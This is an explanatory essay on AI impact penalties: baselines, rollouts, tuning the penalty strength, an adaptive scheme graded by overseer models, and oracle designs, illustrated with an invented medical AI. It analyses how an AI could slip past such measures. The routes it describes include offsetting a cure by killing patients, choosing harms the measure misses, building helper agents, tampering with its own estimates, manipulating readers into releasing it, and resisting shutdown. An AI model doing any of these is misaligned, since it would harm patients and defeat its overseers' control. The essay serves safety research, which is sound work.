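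Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities, which avoids the need to know what would otherwise have happened. Lindner and colleagues recommend this for chaotic surroundings, where even a harmless action soon makes the world look completely different from any single baseline. If every action therefore incurs a large penalty, the AI does best to do nothing. However, comparing probabilities can miss an AI swapping some deaths for others. If one patient in ten on a ward dies each month, an AI that saved those patients and then killed a tenth of the ward at random would leave every patient's chance of dying unchanged.

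### The world had the AI skipped its latest action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action, to remove the reason for offsetting. The AI is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. At the next step the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so leaving it there adds no penalty, and putting it back would be a new change. With this baseline, every penalty did well on both the sushi board and the vase board. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still used it, on the grounds that it never penalizes one action twice and never penalizes inaction.

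A baseline that moves forward at every step misses delayed effects. If the AI drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, skipping the latest action would no longer save it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too. A drug that causes liver cancer ten years later would go unpenalized for the same reason.

The usual repair is an inaction rollout, which is a simulation of what happens if the AI takes no further action. The designers run one from the world after the AI's action and another from the world in which it skipped that action, then compare the two. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later moment. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every moment and give later ones less weight:

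rollout value = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here Vₖ is the value of the simulated world after k steps, for instance how easily the AI could still reach some state. A permanent loss that begins after k steps counts for γᵏ of its full size. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one month, a loss that begins after ten years counts for 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. If the designer chose steps of one day instead, the same loss would count for practically nothing, and the AI would receive almost no penalty for a poison that took ten years to act.

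Another problem with rollouts is that the simulated AI never finishes what it has begun. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because the simulation assumes it does nothing after leaving the ground. As soon as a surgical AI made an incision, it would be penalized for the patient bleeding to death, because nobody in the simulation closes the wound. They suggest simulating what the AI would actually do next.

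### When the present world contains the disease

Doing nothing is a sensible standard of comparison because the world usually suits people well enough already. Shah and colleagues explain that people have acted to make it that way. A room full of unbroken vases, for example, is evidence that the people who live there have taken care not to break them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that people continue to improve the world after the AI arrives, and that evolution has fitted human wants to the surroundings. For example, people evolved to need the oxygen that was already in the air. They therefore use the expected value of the future without the AI as the line between a beneficial AI and a detrimental one. They measure how catastrophic a result is by how far it falls from that line towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences.

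Disease is still the exception, because evolution has adapted parasites to humans as well as humans to their surroundings. A penalty on departures from the present world will protect a patient's tumour along with her kidneys. And an AI that cures her and then kills her has done neither good nor harm if it is judged only by who is alive at the end, because she would have died without it.

Shah and colleagues propose inferring what people want from the state of the world, instead of protecting all of it. Their algorithm looks for the preferences that best explain how a place came to look as it does, given what the people there could have done. In one test, a toy train stopped after ten steps unless somebody gave it a new battery. The robot was rewarded only for standing at a door, though people also wanted the train to keep running. Both a penalty on changes from the starting state and relative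 reachability with the inaction baseline treated using a battery as a side effect, so the train stopped. The new algorithm inferred that somebody wanted the train to run, because one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, and the robot delivered the other battery.

The train is like a patient on regular medication, who gets worse unless somebody acts. A world full of hospitals and unfinished drug trials is also good evidence that people want cures. But the inference depends on knowing what people were able to do. In another test, a person had picked two apples. If the algorithm wrongly assumed that she had been picking for 100 steps, it inferred from the small harvest that she didn't care much about apples. People have lived with cancer throughout history, and an algorithm that overestimated their ability to cure it could infer that they don't mind it. The experiments also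 relied on hand-picked features and a complete model of a very small world.

### Doing nothing in the middle of a treatment

Inaction can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI that drives a car along a winding road. If the AI did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so a stepwise penalty ignores coffee that the AI spills while driving. Similarly, if an AI that controls a ventilator stops acting, the patient dies within minutes. Compared with that outcome, any lasting damage the AI does to her lungs doesn't count as a loss. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, it also penalizes the AI for keeping her alive.

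Using the starting state as the baseline may not help. As Lindner and colleagues note, an AI might take over a car that is already moving, or an intensive care ward full of patients. They think the baseline should be a safe policy. Experts could sometimes write one for a particular task, though this takes a lot of time. Krakovna and colleagues think the baseline should be whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the AI didn't cause it. This makes sense for a stranger's illness, but hospitals don't accept that excuse from a doctor who abandons a patient in their care.

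"Nothing" can also mean several things. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, while most later work compares it with one in which the AI is present but idle. Suppose a hospital dismisses its night staff when it installs an AI. A nurse would look after the patients at night if the hospital had never installed the AI, but nobody would if the AI were installed and idle. The same treatment could look harmful compared with the first world and life-saving compared with the second.

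An operator could exploit this freedom by choosing the default that makes the AI's effects look smallest. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that charges an agent a toll for changes to outside systems, such as financial ledgers, databases or messages to third parties. A contract fixes the default, called the null action, in advance, so the operator can't choose another one after seeing the toll. The contract could still name a bad default.

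*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives up the special role of doing nothing and compares any two treatments. If treatment a is better than a′ on average, the harm rate is the share of patients who nevertheless do worse on a:

harm rate = P(Y(a) < Y(a′))

where Y is the patient's outcome under each treatment. Suppose a new drug cures 70 patients in 100 and the old one cures 60. If 45 would recover on either drug, 25 would recover only on the new one and 15 only on the old one, so the harm rate is 15%. This is closer to how doctors think, because the realistic alternative to a new treatment is usually an older one. But nobody can see how the same patient would have done on both drugs, so researchers have to estimate the overlap. The harm rate also covers only the patients and not the AI's effects on everyone else.

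### Four plans for a cure

An invented example shows how the baseline can change the AI's choice. The AI can do nothing, run trials with volunteers, or experiment on people by force, which produces a slightly better cure. It can also run the volunteer trials, collect its reward and then kill the patients it has saved.

The consented trials have an impact of 50 against the inaction baseline. Of this, 40 comes from the survival of patients who would otherwise have died, and 10 from everything else. The forced experiments have an impact of 70, of which 40 also comes from survival. Offsetting removes the 40 from the trials' impact but adds 5 for other traces of the killings, which leaves 15. With the stepwise baseline, the trials add 50 and the killings add another 45, so offsetting has an impact of 95. The last column uses the inaction baseline but exempts the survival of cured patients.

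| Plan | Task reward | Impact, inaction baseline | Impact, stepwise baseline | Impact, survival exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consented trials | 80 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Forced experiments | 100 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Consented trials, then offsetting | 80 | 15 | 95 | 15 |

The AI chooses the plan with the highest reward after subtracting λ times the impact. The best plan therefore depends on λ:

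| Best plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline | Survival exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced experiments | λ below 0.36 | λ below 1 | λ below 1 |
| Consented trials, then offsetting | 0.36 to 5.33 | never | never |
| Consented trials | never | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 8 |
| Do nothing | above 5.33 | above 1.6 | above 8 |

With the inaction baseline, no penalty strength leads the AI to run the consented trials without then offsetting the effects. Offsetting earns the same reward with less impact, so it always scores higher. If a designer raised λ to stop the forced experiments, the AI would carry out the killings instead.

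Under the stepwise baseline, the AI can choose the acceptable plan, but only for a narrow range of λ. The forced experiments have 20 points more reward than the trials and 20 points more impact, so λ has to be above 1 to rule them out. Above 1.6 (80/50), the penalty on the trials exceeds their reward. Most of that penalty comes from the cure's own benefit. If survival counted for 70 instead of 40 and the reward stayed the same, the trials would have an impact of 80 and no value of λ would work. If the designers can justify leaving survival out of the penalty, the range becomes much wider, and offsetting no longer improves the AI's score even under the inaction baseline.

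### When the AI should undo its effects

An AI should still undo some of what it does. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulated agent never closes it. This penalty is the same whether or not the real agent closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to avoid breaking it by closing the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

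Doctors face this situation when they stop a patient's blood thinner before an operation and have to restart it afterwards to reduce the risk of a stroke. An AI with the stepwise baseline would incur a penalty for the possible stroke when it stopped the drug, and would gain nothing by restarting it. With the inaction baseline, it would have a reason to restart the drug, but also a reason to undo the cure.

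Lindner and colleagues want the AI to undo any effect that was only a means to completing the task, such as an open door or a paused drug. They want it to leave alone whatever follows from the completed task, such as an intact vase or a living patient.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and designing the task reward to protect the result. The agent would receive a reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. A medical AI would receive its reward only while the patients stayed alive. In the example with four plans, offsetting would then receive no reward, and the consented trials would score highest for λ between 1 and 1.6, even with the inaction baseline.

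Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the AI pursue the rewarded states regardless of side effects, for example by keeping patients alive on machines against their wishes. Second, some tasks have no clear final state to reward. Third, an AI that continues to earn rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

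Naiff and Goel suggest that time could help separate good offsetting from bad. The AI would choose a whole plan for some period and compare it with doing nothing over that period. It would have a reason to close the door or restart the blood thinner before the period ended, but no reason to reverse changes from long ago. Reversing those could do serious harm because people may have come to rely on them, as with a drug that patients have taken for years. However, this approach still allows bad offsetting within the period, so a cancer patient whom the AI cured on Monday would be at risk from the penalty until the period ended. It also misses delayed harm that appears after the period.

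Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The designers find the goal state in the graph and forbid the AI to interfere with its direct effects, but allow offsetting everywhere else. If the goal is "the tumour is gone", an arrow leads from it to the patient's survival, so the AI has to leave her alive. The AI may close the incision, restart the paused blood thinner and remove the chemicals left in the laboratory, because none of these conditions is an effect of the tumour's disappearance. If the drug damages her kidneys, the AI may also repair them, because the damage is an effect of the drug and not of the cure.

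This matches the distinction people want, but somebody has to supply the graph, and nobody has a complete one for a human body, let alone a society. The designers would also have to decide how far the protection extends. The patient's return to work results from her survival, so it is only an indirect effect of the cure. If the protection stops at direct effects, the AI may get her dismissed to restore the baseline. If it covers every indirect effect, it will also protect bad ones that people would want the AI to correct. The proposal also requires a task with a definite goal state. An AI rewarded for each promising compound it finds has no such state, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks like this as an open problem.

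## The strength of the penalty and the loopholes it leaves

In the example with four plans and the stepwise baseline, the AI ran the consented trials only when the penalty strength λ was between 1 and 1.6. We can calculate that range because the table gives the reward and impact of every plan. Nobody has such a table for a real AI, so designers have to find λ by trial and error.

### Lowering λ until the AI acts

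The usual procedure is to start with a λ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because designers don't know how fast to lower λ. They could take a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step could skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that this can happen with any fixed step size.

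Suppose a designer starts at λ = 7 and repeatedly halves it. At 7, 3.5 and 1.75 the AI does nothing. At 0.875 the forced experiments score 100 − 0.875 × 70 = 38.75 and the consented trials score 80 − 0.875 × 50 = 36.25, so the AI's first action is to experiment on people by force. A designer who cut λ by a third each time would be sure to land in the safe range, but would need to know the width of that range to choose that step.

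Sometimes no safe range exists. If the forced experiments had an impact of 55 instead of 70, the AI would prefer them to the consented trials at every λ below 4. As λ fell, the forced experiments would become worth doing at 1.82, before the trials did at 1.6, so the AI would go straight from doing nothing to the forced experiments. A safe range exists only if the safe plan earns more reward per unit of impact than any dangerous plan that achieves more. A better measure therefore helps more than careful tuning. If it gave the forced experiments an impact of 500, the safe range would run from about 0.04 to 1.6, and repeatedly halving λ from a higher value would almost certainly reach it.

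Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that low impact may be incompatible with achieving anything. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI research. An AI that foresaw these effects would count them as impact. A cancer cure would get enormous publicity, so the AI might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

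Designers can partly tune the penalty's strength in settings where mistakes are harmless. Lindner and colleagues describe testing an AI in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, as a firm might test a trading system on historical data and then on extreme inputs. But tests in a simulated hospital can only reveal the kinds of harm its builders thought to simulate.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Alex Turner, who devised AUP, proposed a way to give λ a meaningful scale. The designers give the AI a device that makes one paperclip on request, and the impact of using it becomes the unit. They allow the AI a budget of N units. The task reward has an upper limit, and the formula scales the penalty to exceed that limit for any action over budget. In case making a paperclip has an unusually large effect, the AI can use the smallest impact among 50 similar actions as the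 unit.

In a laboratory, the unit of impact might be filling one test tube. Designers could start with a budget of one unit and raise it slowly, which is better than guessing at a λ with no units. They still wouldn't know how many units a consented trial would use, or whether the measure would penalize a forced experiment less.

### The penalty as a price

Lindner and colleagues also explain λ as the price of a constraint. Suppose the designers want the AI to

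maximise task reward, subject to impact ≤ B

where B is a fixed limit. In many problems there is a value of λ at which an AI that maximises reward minus λ times impact chooses the same plan. Mathematicians call this λ a Lagrange multiplier. It says roughly how much more reward the AI could earn if the limit were one unit higher. In the original example, a limit of 60 allows the consented trials and excludes the forced experiments, which gives the same result as a λ between 1 and 1.6.

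However, a penalty and a limit on impact can lead the AI to choose different plans. If the forced experiments have an impact of 55, no penalty strength λ makes the AI choose the consented trials, but a limit of 50 does. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas a limit excludes any plan that exceeds it, however large the reward. The limit has to be accurate, though, because a limit of 49 would also rule out the trials and a limit of 55 would allow the forced experiments.

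Turner and colleagues, quoted by Lindner and colleagues, suggested a looser reading of λ as how wrong the designer thinks the objective might be. This reading could mislead a medical team, who might choose a small λ because they are very confident in their definition of a cure, even though it leaves out everyone who isn't a patient.

### Adjusting λ after each harm

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati add a rule to AUP that changes λ as the AI works, according to how much harm the AI does.

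At each step the AI considers a few possible actions and gives each one a score, U, for how well it serves the task. One of them is always a cautious fallback, written a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to somebody else. Several overseers also score every action. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or anything else that produces a number. If qᵢ(s, a) is the score from overseer i for action a in state s, the penalty is

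Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

and the AI takes the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λₜ · Δ(s, a)

where λₜ is the penalty strength at step t. The overseers' scores replace AUP's auxiliary goals and are much easier to obtain. A language model can easily rate a medical agent's next email for honesty, for example.

After each action, somebody or something reports a loss ℓₜ between 0 (no harm) and 1. The designers choose a target α for the average loss and a step size η, and the method then updates λ:

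λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the increase from one harmful action.

The attraction of the method is its guarantee. Over the first T actions,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is the level at which the penalty outweighs any advantage an action could have over the fallback:

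λ* = max over s and a of (U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)) / Δ(s, a)

or zero if no action has an advantage. The proof is short. Once λ reaches λ*, the AI always takes the fallback, which does no harm, so λ falls again. It can therefore never rise above λ* + η. Adding up all the updates shows that λ has changed by η times the difference between the total loss and αT. Since λ can't have risen far, the total loss can't be far above αT.

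The last term of the bound shrinks as the number of actions, T, grows. With λ* = 1, a starting λ of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the term is 11/T. If the target is 5%, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 16% over the first 100 actions and 6.1% over the first 1,000.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the AI meets. It assumes that a harmless fallback is always available, but a hospital may have none for a patient who is already dying. It also assumes that the overseers give every other action a score at least slightly different from the fallback's, that there are finitely many states and actions, that λ starts no higher than λ* + η, and that the method receives the true loss after each action.

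### What the method achieved in tests

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can gain points by lying, stealing or hurting people. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The fallback was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The figures for the game *Hero of Kendrickstone* are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

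| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 5% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 6.2%, slightly above the target. Overman and Bayati think 100 steps were too few for the last term of the bound to become small. Reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5, so the agent kept only about a quarter of its possible gain over always playing safe. At the 15% target, it lost no reward. In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, the 5% target cut violations from 30% to 6.1% and reward from 435 to 316.2.

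In a separate test on software, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent's rate of harm close to the chosen target, but the agent also solved fewer problems.

Another experiment compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ. An agent crossed a grid where eight species of animals lived, with many animals in summer and few in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent once waited 33 steps in a row in winter, when there was little to harm. When both methods harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable λ and 62 with the fixed one. This is an advantage for medicine, where the risk of the same action varies from one ward to the next.

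These results show that the method can hold a measured rate of harm near a target, but they provide less evidence about harms that nobody measures. In the text games, Sonnet 4.5 played and, in separate calls, counted the violations. Its counts determined both the loss and the fallback, so any kind of harm it overlooked would be missing from both.

The update treats an unrecorded harm as a success and lowers λ. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reported loss average out over time, but a consistent error can keep the true rate of harm above the target by as much as the size of the error.

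Late reports also weaken the guarantee. If each loss is reported up to D actions late, the bound after T actions is larger by D/T. Suppose a medical AI makes 1,000 treatment decisions a year and some drugs cause cancer after ten years, so that D is 10,000. After 20 years and 20,000 decisions, the delay would add 50 percentage points to the bound. The AI would need to make a million decisions to reduce that addition to one percentage point.

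The penalty also applies to the cure itself, because it uses the absolute difference between scores. It penalises a treatment that every overseer rates far above the fallback as heavily as one that they all rate far below it.

Overman and Bayati say that the method controls a long-run average and is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend separate monitoring of individual actions. The method corrects a λ that is too low only after the harm has happened, which may be acceptable for a rash or a rude email but not for an engineered virus. A long run of harmless actions makes this worse, because λ keeps falling until something goes wrong. The loss also can't exceed 1, so if one death counts as 1, a million deaths in one action count the same. Scaling the loss so that a million deaths count as 1 would mean that a single death barely changes λ.

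### When every action has a huge impact

Better tuning doesn't help if the measure itself stops working as the AI becomes more capable. Chaos is one possible cause, because it can make even a harmless action look like a huge change from any single baseline. For example, if a medical AI opens a laboratory window, storms may hit different towns some months later.

Suppose every plan except doing nothing gets the maximum impact of 100. The penalty then no longer differs between the consented trials, which score 80 − 100λ, and the forced experiments, which score 100 − 100λ. The AI chooses the forced experiments if λ is below 1 and does nothing if it is above 1.

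Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AIs get better at prediction. A weak AI doesn't predict its effects on the weather, so its penalty covers only nearby effects and may work well in tests. A more capable version could foresee the storms and either stop acting or ignore the penalty because it is the same for every action. Designers can't solve this by limiting what the AI predicts, because it needs to predict consequences to avoid harmful ones. The problem is worst when ordinary actions, such as moving around, set off chaotic effects. If only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, a heavy penalty on them does little to limit the AI's usefulness.

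One way to keep the penalty from counting tiny disturbances is to describe the world coarsely. Armstrong and Levinstein use variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, not the position of every atom, so most tiny disturbances don't register. Lindner and colleagues suggest, for example, that an AI that forecasts online sales should work with broad totals instead of modelling each customer. But they point out that chaotic effects can grow until they show up in coarse variables too, as a change in the weather does. A very capable AI might also improve its own description of the world, and the designers would then no longer control how coarse it was.

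The other reply is to compare probabilities, as in the example of the voter's breakfast. Nobody can predict which towns the storms will hit, so opening the window receives almost no penalty, whereas releasing a poison makes deaths much more likely and receives a large one. This deals with chaos better than coarse variables do, and it separates accidents from deliberate effects. But it relies partly on the AI's ignorance. If the AI could calculate where the storms would go, opening the window would count as a large impact again. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned the idea into a working penalty.

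### Plans whose harm the measure misses

The AI can also find a harmful plan that happens to score low on the impact measure. Suppose it can run the forced experiments in a region that keeps no health records. The plan still earns a reward of 100, but the measure misses most of the injuries and gives it an impact of 45. The scores below use the stepwise baseline.

| Plan | Reward | Measured impact | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1.2 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 2.5 |
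|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consented trials | 80 | 50 | 55 | 20 | −20 | −45 |
| Forced experiments | 100 | 70 | 65 | 16 | −40 | −75 |
| Unrecorded forced experiments | 100 | 45 | 77.5 | 46 | 10 | −12.5 |

The new plan beats the consented trials at every λ because it has a higher reward and a lower measured impact, and its lead grows as λ increases. The AI stops choosing the plan only when λ is above 2.22, and then the AI does nothing. The safe range from 1 to 1.6 no longer exists, and the designers can't tell this from the scores.

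An AI can choose a plan whose impact the measure underestimates without wanting to deceive anyone, because a wide enough search will find such a plan. Suppose the measure badly underestimates the impact of one plan in a million. An AI that compares ten plans will almost certainly never come across one of these, but an AI that compares ten million almost certainly will, and the plan will score highly because its penalty is too small. The measure can therefore look reliable in tests with a weak AI and fail with a stronger one.

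Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI might think of a loophole that its designers didn't, but they expect the risk to fall as people analyse the measure more closely. They also warn that the AI could lower the penalty by changing how it estimates probabilities, because the penalty is calculated from its own estimates. If the program defines the estimate as "the output of that box over there", the AI could alter the box. One argument is that an AI committed to low impact would preserve the penalty in any future version of itself, but they don't find it fully reassuring.

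### Helpers outside the penalty

AUP measures what the AI itself could do, so an AI might avoid the penalty by building a helper. Stuart Armstrong explored this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his gridworld, a robot can assemble a second robot from nearby parts. The first robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button, but the penalty depends on how easily the first robot could reach a red button.

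With the stepwise baseline, the first robot gets no penalty whenever it does nothing, so once it has built the helper, it can stand still forever while the helper acts without restriction. It can also avoid a penalty for building the helper by programming it to wait two turns before acting. The first robot's own ability to reach the red button then hasn't changed when the penalty is calculated.

Rollouts, which simulate what happens later, don't necessarily close this gap. The robot can program the helper to preserve the robot's abilities as long as the robot behaves as it does in the simulation, and to act without that restriction once it detects any difference. This fails with inaction rollouts, in which the simulated robot does nothing, because the real robot is doing nothing too and the helper can't tell the two cases apart. Inaction rollouts therefore keep some control over the helper.

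With the inaction baseline, the first robot has to give up control of the helper to benefit. If the helper stands beside the red button and obeys orders, the first robot could tell it to press the button, which the measure counts as a gain in ability. A helper that ignores orders leaves the first robot no more able to press the button than before. In Armstrong's example, the helper still can't press the button without causing a penalty, but this is a weaker restriction than preventing it from being able to press the button at all.

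In the earlier laboratory example, an AI was penalised for taking over a neighbouring laboratory because doing so raised the value of each of its two auxiliary goals from 10 to 15. If it instead sets up an independent agent that takes over the laboratory and refuses the AI's orders, both values can stay at 10 and the penalty is zero, even though the neighbours still lose their laboratory.

To count the helper's abilities as the AI's own, a designer would have to define a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could do the same job as a robot, but it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. The AI can also lower its penalty without a helper, by restricting what it will be able to do later. For example, a robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer reach the button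 if it tried.

Penalties on lost abilities are harder to evade. A robot that gives its only legs to a helper can no longer reach the red button, so it gets a penalty unless the helper obeys it. A penalty on both gains and losses, together with many auxiliary goals, leaves the AI much less freedom. Armstrong concedes this but thinks a clever enough AI could satisfy many such conditions at once. It wouldn't need to bring the penalty to zero, only below that of its other plans. His examples show that the loophole exists in small worlds, but we don't know how easily an AI could use it in a hospital.

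### Several AIs that each have a low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider a series of AIs that each have a low impact but together change the world a great deal. Suppose a hundred medical AIs each buy 1% of the world's supply of an ingredient for cancer drugs. Each AI compares the world with one in which it bought nothing but the other 99 still bought theirs, so it calculates that it has used up just 1% of the supply, even though the hundred purchases together leave none for patients.

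Two AIs may be enough to get around the penalty if each is a backup for the other. Suppose both are assigned to run the forced experiments, and either would take over if the other stopped. Each then predicts that the experiments would go ahead without it, so it attributes almost none of the harm to itself.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. In the backup example, each AI would then have to judge its plan as if nobody else would carry it out. They say this patches one problem but doesn't prove that there are no others. People stop patching an idea when they can't think of more objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

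### Penalising gains in power

Turner replies to several of these objections by defining impact as AUP does, as a change in the AI's ability to achieve goals rather than in the state of the world. This definition handles chaos better than a measure based on the weather would. Even if the AI can predict that opening the window will cause a storm in another country, opening it has little impact, because the storm hardly affects what a medical AI could achieve. The definition also covers many harms that nobody has listed. To give tumours to an entire population, Russell's machine would first need access to billions of people. That access would be useful for almost any goal, so the penalty would apply before the first tumour.

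Turner also offers a proof that an AI can't change how well it could achieve its own goal without changing how well it could achieve at least one other. A powerful plan must therefore have some impact by this definition. But the proof covers every goal that a computer could represent, and nobody can check them all. A practical version uses only one or a few auxiliary goals, and the plan may instead change how well the AI could achieve goals outside that set.

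Helpers are harder to deal with, because the penalty applies to the AI's own power and a helper's power is separate. One possible fix is to use the AI's own task as the auxiliary goal. The AI would build a helper only to get more of its task done, so building one would raise the quantity that the penalty measures. But the AI could still program the helper so that continuing to build it and pausing for a step always lead to the same expected result, and the stepwise comparison would then show no gain.

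The argument is strongest for disasters that require an AI to gain control over many people or resources. It is much weaker for harm that the AI can do with the power it already has. A surgical robot, for example, needs no additional power to kill a patient. Turner hopes that with a safe impact measure, even an AI with bad goals would do small bad things instead of big ones, but such a measure could score the death of one patient as a small impact.

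## Allowing the cure while penalising everything else

A cure for a common disease changes how long millions of people live, how much hospitals earn and how many people the world has to feed. A general impact penalty counts all of this against the AI. In the example with four plans, the designers could simply leave the patients' survival out of the penalty, but writing an exemption like this for a real AI is hard. Armstrong and Levinstein think such an exemption is possible because people can describe the benefit they want much more clearly than all the harms they want to avoid.

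### Exempting what the AI writes

The simplest exemption covers the AI's written answer. The AI works in a sealed box and sends out one message, O, such as the recipe for a drug. If the AI fails to switch on, another system sends a random message, so any given message could in principle appear without the AI. The penalty then compares worlds that contain the same message:

d = max over V of |P(V | AI on, O) − P(V | AI off, O)|

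Suppose the recipe works and cancer deaths halve. They would also halve in a world where random text happened to spell out the same recipe, so the fall in deaths adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI also copies itself onto the hospital's computers, the penalty applies, because that would not happen in the random-text world.

This leaves the message as the AI's only way to affect the world, but the message can still do harm. The recipe might be for a drug that cures the patients and makes them infertile, and the penalty would not count the infertility because the same recipe would cause it in both worlds. The message could also manipulate its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that an AI that can only answer questions has at least one possible answer that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. They propose two designs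 that should be safe even then.

One design pays the AI only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, an automatic system hides the answer, waits to see what happens in the real world and scores the answer's accuracy. Otherwise the AI is off, with no reward, before anyone looks at what it wrote. If F is the true value and o is the AI's answer, the reward can be

−(F − o)² if the system hides the answer, and 0 if people read it

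The AI does best by giving its honest average estimate of F, and it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the AI can usefully answer "will this medical treatment work?" only if someone tests the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. A hospital would have to commit to testing drugs without seeing the AI's opinion of them.

The answers also describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits changed when investors saw the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. Ignoring readers' reactions matters little for a tumour, which grows the same way whatever the forecast, but a lot for an epidemic, because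 people who read an alarming forecast may stay at home. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the AI to a list of answers that people already consider safe. An AI that can only name one of 1,000 compounds cannot write an essay to persuade its readers. It must also maximise only the reward for its current answer, or it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Patients are still at risk unless every compound on the list is safe to try.

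### Comparing the AI with a lucky guess

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest exempting a successful result instead of a message. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If that stock outperforms all the others, its owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares the AI's world with one in which a random choice earned the same announcement, A:

d = max over V of |P(V | AI on, A) − P(V | AI off, A)|

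For a medical version, suppose that only one of 1,000 candidate compounds cures the disease. Without the AI, a random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If it is right, the patients recover, newspapers report the cure and hospitals lose income. The same things happen when the AI names the compound, so none of them counts as impact. If the AI also takes over a laboratory to confirm its choice, that does count, because it would not have happened with a lucky guess. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes a success likely when people could have reached it by luck.

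They use an announcement because it is easier to define than success. They warn against ordering the AI to bring about the announcement, since it could do so by fraud. In the world without the AI, nobody is trying to cheat, so the announcement is a fair sign of success.

Its reliability as a sign depends on the trial behind it. Suppose the real cure always passes the trial, while a useless compound passes with some small probability. The table shows the impact if the penalty depends only on whether patients actually recover.

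| Chance that a useless compound passes | Share of lucky guesses that are real cures | Impact of naming the real cure | Impact of naming a useless compound that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 in 100 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With the strict trial, the penalty favours the real cure. With the loose one, about 50 of the 999 useless compounds would pass, so nearly every announcement in the comparison world is false. The penalty then counts a real recovery as an enormous change and pushes the AI towards a useless compound that passes the trial. If the cure isn't on the list, every announcement in the comparison world is false, and naming a useless compound that passes has an impact of zero.

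The list therefore has to contain the cure and be fairly short. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, so that the comparison world is ordinary. A random choice from all possible molecules would almost never cure anything, and the few worlds where it did might be very strange in other ways. The method suits a laboratory that already has a thousand promising compounds better than one that has no idea where to look. It also exempts any harm that comes with the cure. If the only compound that works damages the kidneys, the AI isn't penalised for that damage, because the same compound would cause it in the comparison world, where it was chosen at random.

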